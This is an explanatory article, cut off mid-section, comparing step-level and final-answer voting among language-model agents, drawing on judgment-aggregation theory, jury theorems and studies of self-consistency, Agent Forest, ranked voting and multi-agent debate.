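# Voting on each step or on the final answer in multi-agent language-model reasoning

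## What language-model agents can vote on

A large language model is a program that writes text piece by piece, choosing each piece at random according to probabilities fitted to a large body of writing, so the same model can solve a problem on one run and fail on the next. On a problem with several steps, the model usually writes out its working first, called a reasoning chain, and an early mistake tends to make the later steps wrong. One common remedy is to have several models, or several runs of one model, work on the same problem and then vote. The system's designer has to decide whether they vote on the final answer or on each step.

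Suppose three agents calculate how many books a library holds if it starts with 12 shelves of 20 books, lends out 45 books and then receives 30. The correct results for the three steps are 240, 195 and 225. Agent A gets every step right. Agent B multiplies incorrectly and gets 230, then subtracts and adds correctly to get 215. Agent C multiplies correctly but subtracts 45 from 240 and gets 185, so its final answer is also 215.

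Under *final-answer voting*, each agent works through the whole problem and the system counts only the last line of each chain. Here the wrong answer, 215, wins two votes to one. Under *step-level voting*, the agents vote on a single step (or a single action, when the task is to play a game or operate a web browser), and the winner becomes the starting point for the next. In the example, 240 wins the first step two votes to one. Agent B now continues from 240 and, subtracting correctly as before, gets 195. A also gets 195, so C's 185 loses. All three then add 30 to 195, and the system returns 225.

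The votes were counted correctly under both schemes. Two of the three agents calculated correctly on each operation, but two of the three finished with the wrong number because different agents made the two errors. Both errors led to the same wrong answer, which may or may not happen with real agents. If they had led to different wrong answers, no final answer would have had a majority.

### Majorities and pluralities

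Each agent is one voter, which can be a separate model or one of several independent samples from the same model. Self-consistency, the best-known form of final-answer voting, samples all its chains from one model and takes the most frequent answer. *Decision Protocols in Multi-Agent Large Language Model Conversations* (2026) also uses the same model for every agent, but gives each a different persona. These votes are counted separately, but copies of one model can make the same mistake, and voting cannot remove a mistake that most of the voters share.

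An option may need a majority or only a plurality to win. *An Introductory Course to Judgment Aggregation* (Slavkovik, 2016), lecture notes for researchers who build multi-agent systems, gives the usual definitions. A decision has a *majority* if more than half of the voters support it, and a *plurality* if it has more supporters than any other option. The two are equivalent when there are two options and an odd number of voters, but they can differ when answers are open-ended. If five agents answer 225, 225, 215, 205 and 235, then 225 has a plurality with two votes, but no answer has a majority.

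Researchers who work on language models often write "majority voting" for both majority and plurality voting, so a reported gain from "majority voting" may rest on answers that most of the agents did not give. *EMS* (2026), a method for stopping a vote early once the leader can no longer lose, describes standard majority voting as taking the most frequent response, which is plurality. *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents* (2026) also uses plurality under that name, with a prompt that instructs a model to group equivalent answers, pick the largest group and, in a tie, take the first tied answer in the list. *Decision Protocols in Multi-Agent Large Language Model Conversations*, however, sets thresholds in its consensus procedures: 50% of the agents for a majority, 66% for a supermajority and all of them for unanimity.

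Grouping equivalent answers is easy when the answers are numbers. Grouping equivalent steps is harder, because two agents can word the same step differently or reach the same result by different routes. Counting only identical steps then misses their agreement. Step-level voting works most naturally when the task defines what a step is, as in a puzzle with legal moves.

### Three judges and a contract

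Legal scholars encountered the library problem long before language models existed. *Complexity of Judgment Aggregation* (Endriss, Grandi and Porello, 2014) retells the standard case, which goes back to Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager. Three judges must decide whether a defendant is liable for breach of contract. She is liable if there was a binding contract and she broke it.

| | Binding contract? | Broken? | Liable? |
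|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | yes | yes | yes |
| Judge 2 | yes | no | no |
| Judge 3 | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

Every judge is consistent, but the majorities affirm both premises and reject the conclusion that follows from them. Kornhauser and Sager called this the doctrinal paradox. The philosopher Philip Pettit generalised it as the *discursive dilemma*, a case in which majorities on the premises imply a conclusion that the majority rejects.

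A court has two obvious ways to resolve this. Under the *premise-based procedure*, which corresponds to step-level voting, it votes on each premise and derives the verdict, so the defendant is liable. Under the *conclusion-based procedure*, which corresponds to final-answer voting, it votes only on the verdict, and she is not liable. Endriss and colleagues point out that the conclusion-based procedure leaves the premises undecided. Final-answer voting has the same gap, because the system returns an answer along with several chains of reasoning that may contradict one another about how to reach it. Step-level voting leaves a single chain in which every step won a vote.

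The two methods can disagree only when the premise-based verdict is liable and the majority verdict is not. If more than half of the judges find the defendant liable, then more than half accept each premise, so the premise-based verdict must be the same. The converse does not hold, as the table shows and as Camps, Mora and Saumell (2010) observe in *A General Method for Deciding about Logically Constrained Issues*. In the library example, whenever a majority of agents has every step right, a majority is also right at each step. Voting on the steps can also give the right answer when only one agent, or none, has every step right.

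The contract case is an instance of a general problem. Grandi (2018), in *The Common Structure of Paradoxes in Aggregation Theory*, proved that issue-by-issue majorities are guaranteed to be consistent only if the rules linking the issues can be broken into conditions on at most two issues each. A rule linking two premises to a conclusion involves three. Other ways of counting votes do not help much. Dietrich and List (2026), in *Collective intelligence through aggregation*, proved that for problems with this kind of link, no method can meet six modest demands together: accept any consistent set of individual judgments, return a consistent collective one, treat voters alike, treat rival views alike, settle each issue only from the votes on it, and keep its verdict when one more voter comes to agree with it. The premise-based procedure gives up the fifth demand, since it ignores the judges'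 views on liability. That seems reasonable when the premises fully determine the conclusion, as they do in arithmetic.

*The doctrinal paradox* (Alabert and Farré, 2018) compares voting on each premise with voting on the conclusion, in a model where every judge is right about each premise with the same probability, above one half, and all errors are independent. Voting on the premises did better for every committee size and every level of competence, provided that wrongly accepting a claim and wrongly rejecting one count equally. We can apply the model to three judges who are each right about a premise 90% of the time. Where both premises are true, premise-based voting wrongly rejects the claim 5.5% of the time and conclusion-based voting 9.5%. Where one premise is false, they wrongly accept it 2.7% and 2.3% of the time. Voting on the conclusion is therefore slightly more cautious about accepting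 claims, but with these judges it is better only if a wrongful acceptance is more than nine times as bad as a wrongful rejection.

Rabinowicz and Bovens (2004), in *Democracy and Argument*, find that the premise-based procedure is clearly superior if the aim is to reach the truth for the right reasons, without a mistake on the way. If any route to the truth will do, it is still better in most cases, but voting on the conclusion is sometimes more reliable. The library example can be adapted to show such a case. Suppose A works correctly, B and C both write 230 at the first step, and B later adds 40 instead of 30. B's two errors cancel, so it ends on the correct answer, 225. The final vote then goes to 225, with A and B in favour, while a vote on each step adopts 230 at the start and ends on 215.

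The comparison between courts and agents is inexact. Judges vote on all the premises at once, each from her own view of the case, and an outvoted judge keeps her opinion. Agents in a step-level system vote in sequence from an agreed state. When agent B loses the vote on 230, it continues from 240 and never produces its answer of 215, so there is no separate tally of final answers to contradict the step votes. The dilemma appears only when someone runs both schemes on the same problem. Voting in sequence also makes each vote matter more. A court that gets the first premise wrong can still judge the second on its merits, but agents that adopt a wrong step all continue from it, including the ones that voted against it.

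The law also determines which issues a court treats as premises. Dietrich and List warn that premise-based results depend on which issues the group treats as premises, and that there may be no clear way to choose them when the issues are interconnected in complex ways. For language-model agents, the system's designer has to make that choice.

Experiments with language-model agents give a separate reason to examine the intermediate steps. *DiscernBench* (2026), a benchmark for such agents in institutional settings, cites studies of debates in which adding agents failed to improve the reasoning, amplified misleading arguments or led to shallow agreement. Based on these findings, it suggests that evaluators should check whether the final answer is correct and also how intermediate judgments spread, are suppressed or receive unequal weight.

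### Ten steps at 90 percent

The case for voting rests on a theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. *Jury Theorems* (2021), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, states it for a group that chooses between two possible answers by majority. If each voter has the same probability of being right, above one half, and the voters' errors are independent, then the probability that the majority is right rises as the group grows (in odd numbers, to avoid ties) and approaches 1.

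If voters are right less than half the time, the theorem reverses, and a larger group is more likely to be wrong. Secret ballots do not guarantee independence, because voters who never communicate can still make the same mistake if they rely on the same misleading evidence. *Bridging Dependence* (2026) lists a further assumption, that there are exactly two alternatives. This holds for a yes/no verdict but not for the answer to a sum.

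Suppose three agents each try to solve a ten-step problem. Each agent's per-step accuracy *p*, the probability of getting a step right when all earlier steps are right, is 0.9. If errors are independent and one wrong step always leads to a wrong answer, a single agent answers correctly with probability 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35.

That is below one half, so Condorcet's competence condition fails for whole chains even though it holds for individual steps. With *p* = 0.9, it fails for chains of seven or more steps. The effect of a final vote depends on which answers the wrong chains reach. Suppose first that they all reach the same wrong answer. The correct answer then wins only if at least two of the three agents have it. If each agent is right with probability *q*, this happens with probability 3*q*² − 2*q*³. For *q* = 0.35 that is 0.28, so three agents voting do worse than one agent alone.

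Suppose instead that no two wrong chains agree. Two correct agents still win the vote, but a single correct agent is now in a three-way tie rather than outvoted. Exactly one agent is correct with probability 0.44, and a random tie-break picks its answer a third of the time, so the probability that the vote is correct rises to about 0.43.

Voting at each step uses the same formula, but each voter is much more likely to be right. For *p* = 0.9, the majority is right with probability 0.972 at each step and about 0.75 (0.972¹⁰) over all ten. This estimate is conservative because it assumes that two agents who err on the same step choose the same wrong option. If their errors always differ and ties are broken at random, the probability over ten steps rises to 0.83. The agents still write thirty steps in all, but they have to wait for one another ten times.

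More agents change the picture in different ways:

| Number of agents | Final vote, wrong answers coincide | Final vote, wrong answers all differ | Vote at each step, wrong options coincide |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| 3 | 0.28 | 0.43 | 0.75 |
| 5 | 0.23 | 0.63 | 0.92 |
| 11 | 0.15 | 0.94 | 0.997 |

The first column of results shows Condorcet's theorem in reverse, with the majority becoming less accurate as agents are added. In the second column, the errors are scattered, which helps voting on the final answer. Correct chains all end at the same number while wrong ones split their votes, so two agents with the right answer can outvote any number of agents that each give a different wrong answer. Adding agents also makes it more likely that at least two have the right answer. With eleven agents and fully scattered errors, voting on steps loses most of its advantage over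 voting on the final answer.

List and Goodin (2001), in *Epistemic Democracy*, extend the jury theorem from majorities to pluralities. Each voter must be more likely to choose the correct option than any particular wrong one, but can be right less than half the time. The correct option is then the most likely plurality winner, and its chance of winning approaches certainty as the number of independent voters grows. In the ten-step problem, an agent is right with probability 0.35 and wrong with probability 0.65, so extra agents eventually help a final vote as long as no single wrong answer attracts more than about 54% of the errors.

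It can take many voters for the correct option to win reliably, though. One of List and Goodin's calculations comes close to this case. It has five options, and each voter picks the correct one with probability 0.35, the strongest rival with probability 0.20 and each of the other three with probability 0.15. The correct option is the sole plurality winner with probability 0.51 for 11 voters, 0.88 for 51 and 0.97 for 101. These probabilities depend on its lead over the strongest rival. If 51 voters each pick the correct option with probability 0.4, it wins with probability 0.77 when the most likely error has probability 0.3, and 0.61 when that error has probability 0.35.

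Voting on the final answer works poorly for long problems, even when the wrong answers are scattered. On a hundred-step problem with the same per-step accuracy, a single agent finishes correctly about once in 38,000 attempts, so eleven agents will almost never produce one correct answer, let alone two. If the same eleven agents vote at each step and their errors are independent, they finish correctly 97% of the time.

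## Voting on final answers, and the first direct comparison with voting on each step

### Self-consistency

Voting on final answers works best when the wrong answers differ from one another. *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2022) bases its method, self-consistency, on the hypothesis that they usually do. A problem often has several correct routes to its one right answer, while mistakes tend to lead to different wrong answers.

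Self-consistency has three steps. First, the user gives the model a few worked examples (eight for arithmetic) so that it writes out its reasoning before answering. Second, the model answers the same question many times, sampling at random from the likely next pieces of text so that the chains of reasoning differ. Researchers at the time mostly used greedy decoding, in which the model always takes the most probable next piece and so produces a single fixed chain. Third, a program extracts the answer from each chain, ignores the reasoning and returns the most frequent answer. If *m* chains end in the answers *a*₁, …, *a*ₘ, the program returns the answer *a* that maximises Σ 1(*a*ᵢ = *a*), where 1(·) equals one for a match and zero otherwise.

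In one test problem, a 60-mile bike trip has a stop after 20 miles and another 15 miles before the end, and the task is to find the distance between the stops. With greedy decoding, Google's PaLM-540B left out the last 15 miles and answered 40. Two of its sampled chains gave the correct answer, 25. One subtracted both 20 and 15 from 60, and the other placed the second stop at mile 45 and subtracted 20.

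Wang and colleagues sampled 40 chains per question and averaged the results over ten runs. On GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school word problems, voting raised PaLM-540B's accuracy from 56.5% with one greedy chain to 74.4%. GPT-3 (the code-davinci-002 version) rose from 60.1% to 78.0%, LaMDA-137B from 17.1% to 27.7%, and the much smaller UL2-20B from 4.1% to 7.3%. All these models date from 2022 or earlier.

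Voting improved LaMDA's accuracy even though its average was 17%, far below one half. This is possible because the correct answer needs only a plurality to win, and because there are some questions that the model usually gets right. Voting did not help LaMDA on a different task, joining the last letters of four words, where it scored 8.2% with and without the vote.

The researchers also tried weighting each vote by the probability that the model had assigned to the chain. With an adjustment for length, this gave PaLM 74.1% on GSM8K, about the same as counting every vote equally, because the model assigned nearly the same probability to right and wrong chains. The share of chains that agreed on the winning answer was more informative. Answers with a larger share were correct more often, so a narrow win can indicate that the answer is less reliable.

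Sampling forty chains takes about forty times as much computation as sampling one, and Wang and colleagues suggest starting with five or ten, which give most of the gain. The winning answer can also rest on faulty reasoning. For example, one PaLM chain correctly concluded that Albany, Georgia, is not the most populous Albany in the United States, but gave slightly wrong populations for both it and Albany, New York.

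### Agent Forest

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *More Agents Is All You Need*, tested how much sampling and voting alone could improve a model's performance. Their method, Agent Forest, needs no worked examples. It asks a model the same question *N* times, scores each output by its total similarity to the others, and returns the one with the highest score. For numbers and multiple-choice options, two outputs are similar only if they match, so this is a plurality vote. Two computer programs rarely match exactly, so for code the method measures similarity with BLEU, which scores overlap in wording.

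The table gives accuracy for one sample and for a vote over 40 samples, averaged over ten runs. MATH is a harder benchmark than GSM8K, and the GPT models are the June 2023 versions.

| Model | GSM8K, one sample | GSM8K, 40 samples | MATH, one sample | MATH, 40 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-13B | 0.35 | 0.59 | 0.03 | 0.09 |
| Llama2-70B | 0.54 | 0.74 | 0.05 | 0.11 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 0.73 | 0.85 | 0.29 | 0.39 |
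| GPT-4 | 0.88 | – | 0.40 | – |

A vote over 40 samples from the 13-billion-parameter Llama scored higher than one sample from the 70-billion-parameter version on both benchmarks, and a vote over 40 samples from GPT-3.5-Turbo came close to one sample from GPT-4. A single GPT-3.5-Turbo sample used about 235 tokens (pieces of text) on a GSM8K problem, so a vote over 40 used roughly 9,400.

Li and colleagues conclude that harder tasks benefit more, based on relative gain, which is the improvement divided by the single-sample accuracy. Llama2-13B's accuracy rose from 35% to 59% on GSM8K, a relative gain of 69%, and from 3% to 9% on MATH, a relative gain of 200%. In percentage points, however, the gain on GSM8K was four times as large.

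### A sum of products

GSM8K and MATH differ in many ways, so Li and colleagues designed a task in which they could vary one kind of difficulty at a time. The model has to add up *S* products, *a*₁*b*₁ + *a*₂*b*₂ + … + *a*ₛ*b*ₛ, and say which of *K* intervals contains the total. With *S* = 2, it might have to place (7 × −3) + (4 × 9) = 15. *S* sets the number of steps. Each factor is a random whole number between −*I* and *I*, so a larger *I* makes the multiplications harder. The total is equally likely to fall in any of the *K* intervals, so a random guess is right with probability 1/*K*.

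The experiment used the November 2023 version of GPT-3.5-Turbo and compared one sample with a vote over 40, again averaging over ten runs:

- As *I* rose from 10 to 400, the gain from voting grew, peaked at 100 to 200 and then shrank.
- As *S* rose from 1 to 8, the gain grew throughout, from 4% to 18% with *I* = 10 and *K* = 2, and from 16% to 48% with *I* = 100 and *K* = 4.
- As *K* rose from 4 to 32, accuracy fell.

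These percentages are ambiguous. Li and colleagues call them relative gains but, for this task, describe them as the difference between the two accuracies. If a single sample is right 40% of the time, a 48% gain would raise accuracy to 59% if it is relative, or to 88% if it is a difference in percentage points.

Final-answer voting helps more as these problems get longer, although the ten-step example suggested that length is its weakness. Eight steps are still few enough for a fair number of chains to be right, and the lower accuracy of a single sample leaves more room for improvement. A chain that gets the sum wrong can also still land in the right interval, since there are only four. The decline at *I* = 400 is closer to what we would expect from the example, because the individual multiplications become so hard that too few chains are correct for the right answer to win the vote.

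Li and colleagues then asked the model to state the result of every step and examined each step separately. All the products were equally hard, but a single sample became less accurate with each step because it carried earlier errors forward. Voting on the results improved accuracy at every step and reduced the decline.

### Feeding the winner forward

*Step-wise Agent Forest* votes on each step, so only the winning result reaches the next step. The model first splits the task into steps. The system samples several answers to the first step and holds a vote, then rewrites the task with the winning answer in place of that step. If −21 wins the vote on 7 × −3, for example, every later call uses −21. The system repeats this until no steps remain.

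Li and colleagues tested this version with *S* = 8 and *K* = 4, raising *I* from 100 to 400. They report that it improved on ordinary Agent Forest, with gains rising from 15% to 42% as *I* increased. This is an early direct comparison of the two schemes on the same problems, but they do not name the baseline where they give these figures. The paper's definition of a gain for this task suggests that the baseline is a single sample. However, final-answer voting had already gained up to 48% with *I* = 100 and *K* = 4, apparently at *S* = 8, while step-wise voting gained only about 15% at the same setting. If both figures had the same baseline and units, step-wise voting would have done worse than final-answer voting, contrary to the reported improvement. The 15% to 42% is therefore more likely to be the improvement over final-answer voting.

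On that reading, the advantage of voting on steps was largest at *I* = 400, where the gain from final-answer voting had begun to shrink. This would be expected if correct chains become rare while most agents still get any given product right.

Whether the comparison is fair depends partly on how much computation each method uses. Li and colleagues do not give the number of samples per step or the total computation for the step-wise version. Forty samples at each of eight steps would take 320 calls to the model, compared with 40 for final-answer voting. To show how much this could matter, the table gives the probability of naming the right interval, assuming that errors are independent, that one wrong step makes the sum wrong, and that a wrong sum is equally likely to fall in any of the four intervals.

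| Per-step accuracy | 40 whole chains (40 calls) | 5 votes per step, errors coincide (40 calls) | 5 votes per step, errors all differ (40 calls) | 40 votes per step (320 calls) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | over 99% | 95% | over 99% | over 99% |
| 80% | 84% | 72% | 97% | over 99% |

When each scheme uses 40 calls and per-step accuracy is 80%, voting on steps is better than voting on final answers if agents make different errors on a step, and worse if they make the same error. With 320 calls, voting on steps is almost perfect in both rows.

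The number of calls is only one measure of cost, however, because a call that handles one step produces much less text than a call that works through all eight. Forty votes per step and forty whole chains both require 320 worked steps, so they generate about the same amount of text. The step-wise system still has to process the task again on every call and run its eight votes in sequence. The 320-call version may be a fair match for 40 whole chains if the user pays mainly for generated text, but not if the user pays by the call or needs a quick answer.

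Step-wise Agent Forest also changes two things at once, since it both splits the problem into parts and votes on each part. A model may multiply more accurately when it is given one product at a time, even without a vote. Separating the two effects would require a third condition that splits the task in the same way but takes one sample per step, which Li and colleagues do not report.

The same difficulty affects the other staged method, Hierarchical Agent Forest. For a problem with 32 intervals, it first picks one of eight broad intervals and then searches within it for the answer. This raised GPT-3.5-Turbo's accuracy from 21% to 31%. When GPT-3.5-Turbo made the broad choice and GPT-4 the fine one, accuracy was 47%, compared with 35% for GPT-4 working directly on 32 intervals. Settling an intermediate result first clearly helped, but these figures do not show how much of the gain came from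 voting.

### Ranked ballots and early stopping

Later researchers have tried to improve final-answer voting itself. An ordinary ballot records only an agent's first choice. Wang, Wang and Huang (2025), in *Ranked Voting based Self-Consistency of Large Language Models*, had each agent rank several possible answers and compared three ways of counting the rankings. Instant-runoff voting repeatedly eliminates the answer with the fewest first places and transfers its votes, until one answer has a majority. A Borda count gives points for each position, such as three for first place, two for second and one for third. Reciprocal-rank voting gives points that fall off faster, with 1 for first place, ½ for second and ⅓ for third.

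One of their examples has eight ballots. Three rank the answers *a*, *b*, *c*; two rank them *b*, *c*, *a*; and three rank them *c*, *a*, *b*. In an ordinary vote, *a* and *c* tie at three each. Instant-runoff voting eliminates *b*, whose two ballots go to *c*, and *c* wins five to three. But a Borda count gives *a* 17 points, *c* 16 and *b* 15, and reciprocal-rank voting also picks *a*. The choice of counting rule can therefore change the answer even when the agents' rankings stay the same.

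With eight responses per question, the best ranked-voting method raised GPT-3.5-Turbo's average over six benchmarks from 71.36% under ordinary self-consistency to 76.69%. Most of that gain came from two tasks, unscrambling words and reasoning about dates. For GPT-4-Turbo (April 2024), the best method added only 0.48 points, from 86.93% to 87.41%. Ranked voting also reduced ties. With Llama-3-8B on CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday-knowledge questions, 5.08% of ordinary votes ended in a tie, compared with 2.29% of reciprocal-rank votes.

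*EMS* aims to reduce the number of agents that need to vote. Its system stops the vote as soon as the leading answer is ahead of the runner-up by more votes than there are agents left. If the first five of nine agents agree, the other four cannot change the result. The system first asks the agents that have most often voted for the winning answer on similar questions, so a decisive lead tends to appear sooner.

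The experiment used nine models from seven companies, including GPT-4.1, Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek-V3. Across five benchmarks, average accuracy was 87.01% whether all nine models voted or the vote stopped early, but stopping early cut the average number of agents from 9.00 to 5.84 and the tokens per question by 44%. Easy questions accounted for much of the saving. On GSM8K, 90.1% of votes ended after five agents, compared with 33.3% on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions.

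In principle, the stopping rule cannot change the winner. Yet *EMS* reports that on 7 of the 198 GPQA questions, stopping early gave a wrong answer that a full vote would have corrected. It also reports identical accuracy for the two methods. These results are hard to reconcile unless some agents answered differently in separate runs.

In the same experiment, voting added less with stronger models. The best single model scored 95.68% on GSM8K, and all nine together scored 97.27%. Adding voters also seems to help less after the first few. *More Agents Improve Math Problem Solving but Adversarial Robustness Gap Persists* reports that accuracy rises most between one and five agents, and that the gains diminish beyond about ten. In the *EMS* experiment, going from 9 to 13 agents on GPQA added 1.52 points and increased token use by 29.9%.

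### Voting on provisional answers

*ReHoPER* (Ahmadnia and Caragea, 2026) describes a scheme that lies between the two kinds of voting. The model first answers the question directly, then follows six separate paths of up to ten steps each. At every step it writes a new list of questions that might help, answers the first one it has not yet dealt with, adds the result to that path's history and gives a provisional answer to the original problem. The system then counts up to 61 votes, one from the direct answer and one from each step, and returns the most frequent answer.

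Every vote is for a final answer, as in self-consistency, but the system collects votes after each step, as in step-level voting. An agent that reaches the right answer halfway and later loses it therefore still contributes some correct votes. However, agents don't vote on intermediate results, and no winning result is copied from one path to another. In the library example, agent B would keep its incorrect 230 in its history and build its later provisional answers on it. A path that goes wrong early can contribute ten wrong votes. Longer paths also get more votes than paths that stop after two or three steps, and votes from the same path share a history, so 61 votes provide less independent evidence than 61 separate chains would.

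Ahmadnia and Caragea matched the amount of computation more closely than Li and colleagues did. Each step of ReHoPER takes three calls, to plan, answer and predict, so a full run makes up to 181 calls. They therefore compared ReHoPER with self-consistency with both 61 and 181 samples. One task was to take the second-to-last letter of each of six words and join the letters together. The table gives accuracy averaged over three prompt styles.

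| Model | Self-consistency, 61 samples | Self-consistency, 181 samples | ReHoPER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 17.2% | 16.7% | 68.5% |
| Phi-4 | 4.8% | 4.4% | 35.6% |
| Qwen3 | 44.0% | 44.0% | 63.2% |
| Mistral Small | 0.0% | 0.1% | 2.0% |

Tripling the number of whole-chain votes barely changed the scores. More samples cannot help where a model's most common answer is wrong. Running times were not matched exactly. With Llama, ReHoPER took 11 hours 15 minutes and the 181-sample vote took about 9 hours, but ReHoPER was faster with the other three models. On the easiest version of the task, the last letters of four words, Llama scored between 92% and 93% with all three methods.

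ReHoPER's gains come from improvement in the individual reasoning paths as well as from voting. Ahmadnia and Caragea tracked accuracy step by step on the four-word version of the second-to-last-letter task. The latest provisional answers tended to become more accurate as the model answered more intermediate questions. A vote that also counted the earlier answers was usually more accurate than a vote on the latest ones alone.

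Much of the advantage also disappears when the model reasons at length by itself. Qwen3 has a thinking mode, in which it works through a problem before answering. On the six-word task, with no added instruction on how to reason, ReHoPER raised Qwen3's score from 36.0% to 59.6% with thinking turned off. With thinking turned on, self-consistency scored 85.2% and ReHoPER 84.4%.

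## Debate followed by a vote

In self-consistency and the variants described so far, no agent sees another agent's work. In a debate, the agents first answer independently, then read one another's responses and revise their own. After one or more rounds, the system counts the final answers. Yilun Du and colleagues tested this protocol in 2023 and reported gains for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on arithmetic, factual questions and short biographies, according to *Beyond Symmetric Agents* (Ferreira, Liu and Zheng, 2026).

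The agents usually exchange whole responses, so they read each other's reasoning steps, but they still vote only on answers. In the library example, A's correct 225 lost to the 215 that B and C both reached. If B reads the other two chains, it can see that both have 240 where it has 230 and correct itself, and 225 then wins the vote. But A may instead switch to 215 because the other two agents agree on it. Either can happen because the protocol does not settle any step before the agents continue.

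### Five agents and seven benchmarks

Any gain from a debate could come from the agents reading each other's answers or from the vote at the end. To separate the two, *Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) compared debates with a vote on the agents' first answers. It used five copies of one model and 100 to 300 questions from each of seven benchmarks, which covered arithmetic, word problems (GSM8K), medicine, formal logic, sentence completion, common sense and judging which of two texts is more helpful or less harmful.

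They tried three kinds of debate. In a full debate, every agent reads every other agent's latest response. In a sparse debate, each agent reads only some of the others' responses. In a centralised debate, one agent combines the responses into a new one. The table gives average accuracy over the seven benchmarks.

| | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 72.0% | 62.0% |
| Full debate, 2 rounds | 73.8% | 69.3% |
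| Full debate, 5 rounds | 70.5% | 67.6% |
| Sparse debate, 2 rounds | 73.3% | 69.9% |
| Sparse debate, 5 rounds | 71.6% | 67.5% |
| Centralised debate, 2 rounds | 65.5% | 60.9% |
| Centralised debate, 5 rounds | 66.7% | 56.7% |
| Vote without debate | 76.9% | 72.4% |

The vote without debate had the highest average for both models, although it used five responses per question and a full two-round debate used fifteen. With Qwen, its lead came entirely from arithmetic, where the vote scored 99% and the full two-round debate scored 76%. On the other six benchmarks, the vote averaged 73.2% and that debate averaged 73.4%. With Llama, the vote was about two points ahead of the best debate even without arithmetic. In a smaller test with three GPT-4 agents and four benchmarks, the vote and the debates were always within two points of each other.

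Earlier studies often found that debate beat voting, but Choi and colleagues attribute part of that advantage to how those studies extracted answers from the agents' responses. On GSM8K with Qwen2.5-7B, a two-round debate scored 75.3% and the vote 67.0% with the extraction program from earlier work. When the agents had to end with their answer in a fixed format, the debate scored 88.7% and the vote 94.0%. The older program had missed many correct answers, and more of them in the vote.

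### Why expected belief stays constant

Choi and colleagues explain their results with a model of how agents change their answers. Each agent has a weight for each possible answer. To respond, it draws a list of probabilities from a Dirichlet distribution with those weights (a distribution over lists of probabilities that add up to one), then picks an answer according to those probabilities. Averaged over the draws, the probability of giving an answer is its weight divided by the total weight. After each round, the agent adds one to an answer's weight for every agent that gave that answer, including itself.

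Suppose five identical agents choose between 225, which is correct, and 215, with weights 3 and 2, so each is right with probability 0.6. If four of the five answer 225, the weights become 7 and 3, and every agent's belief in the right answer rises to 0.7. If only one answers 225, the weights become 4 and 6, and that belief falls to 0.4. On average three agents are right, which makes the weights 6 and 4 and leaves the belief at 0.6.

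The same thing happens with any starting weights. Let *p* be an agent's belief in the right answer, *S* its total weight and *n* the number of responses it reads. The right answer starts with weight *pS*. If the agents it reads are right with average probability *p*, this weight grows by *np* on average, so the expected new belief is

(*pS* + *np*) / (*S* + *n*) = *p*.

A *martingale* is a quantity whose expected next value always equals its current value. In this model, debate can move a group towards the truth or away from it, but on average an agent is no more likely to be right at the end than at the start.

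A vote after debate can still be less accurate than a vote on the first answers. In the example, a vote on the first answers is right with probability 0.683. After one round of reading, each agent is still right 60% of the time on average, but the vote is right with probability 0.667 because all five beliefs have moved together and the agents' errors are no longer independent.

The result holds only if each agent reads agents that are, on average, as likely to be right as it is. This condition is met when identical agents all read one another, or when each agent rereads only its own answer. It can fail when the agents form a ring and read only their neighbours, as in the sparse debates, although Choi and colleagues found that beliefs in those debates changed little from one round to the next. When the agents differ in ability but all read one another, the group's pooled belief still stays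 constant if every agent starts with the same total weight.

The model's most important assumption is that agents count answers and ignore the arguments for them. A right answer therefore has the same weight as a wrong one, however good the reasoning behind each.

The measured accuracies fit the model only roughly. Over five rounds of full debate, the average Qwen agent stayed at about 80% on medicine but fell from 49% to 40% on formal logic. The average Llama agent rose from 63% to 70% on arithmetic between the first two rounds. These figures also seem to start after the agents have read one another's answers once. A Qwen agent working alone scored 81% on arithmetic, but the average in the first listed round was 54%. If the figures do start there, the first exchange lowered accuracy sharply, which a neutral process would not do on average.

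### Giving correct answers more influence

In this model, debate improves when correct answers have more influence than wrong ones. Choi and colleagues tested this by keeping an agent's answer unchanged once it was correct. With Qwen2.5-7B and five rounds of full debate, average accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.9%, compared with 76.9% for a vote without debate. A real system can't do this because it would need the correct answers in advance.

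They also tried two rules that use the majority as a substitute. The first has an agent keep its answer if it matched the majority in the previous round, and the second has it adopt the majority answer with 30% probability. These rules scored 75.2% and 75.8%, recovering most of what the debate had lost but doing no better on average than voting at the start.

Other researchers have looked for signals of correctness that do not depend on the majority. *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) has agents report their confidence and gives confident answers more weight. If confidence correlates with correctness, expected belief in the right answer rises from round to round. *Learning from Self-Debate* (2026) trains models to criticise what they read. This has the same effect if their criticism tends to favour correct answers. *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate*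 (2026) contrasts the martingale result with a theorem by Hu and colleagues (2025), who model agents as inferring hidden concepts from one another's responses. They prove that, under certain conditions, debate beats a vote on the first answers. The two theorems are compatible because they make different assumptions about what agents learn from reading each other's responses.

In *When Debate Helps*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) treat the martingale as a boundary case and count the questions that debate corrects and those it spoils. Suppose a vote on the first answers gets 70 of 100 questions right. On 12 of the other 30, at least one agent has the right answer but is outvoted, and on the remaining 18 no agent has it. If debate then corrects 6 of the 12 and 1 of the 18 but spoils 3 of the 70, it gains four questions overall. Debate therefore adds little when the agents' first answers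 are nearly all the same, or when the agents cannot tell a good minority answer from a bad one.

One experiment compared debate among four Qwen3-4B agents, followed by a vote, with a 20-sample vote at a matched budget. Over eight sets of questions, debate averaged 74.8% and voting alone averaged 71.6%. Most of this difference comes from 60 questions on moral scenarios, where debate scored 50% and voting alone scored 30%. Across the other seven sets, debate led by 0.8 points on average. In a separate test, the older and smaller Qwen2.5-3B gained almost nothing from debate.

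### Overturning a wrong majority

Debates can produce large gains on logic puzzles. Wu, Li and Li (2025), in *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?*, used puzzles in which each character is a knight who always tells the truth, a knave who always lies or a spy who may do either. Three agents each assigned a role to every character, then discussed the characters one at a time. Each agent could revise its answer for a character before the discussion moved to the next. After the last discussion, a separate majority vote decided each character's role, and a supervisor model, such as GPT-5, broke ties.

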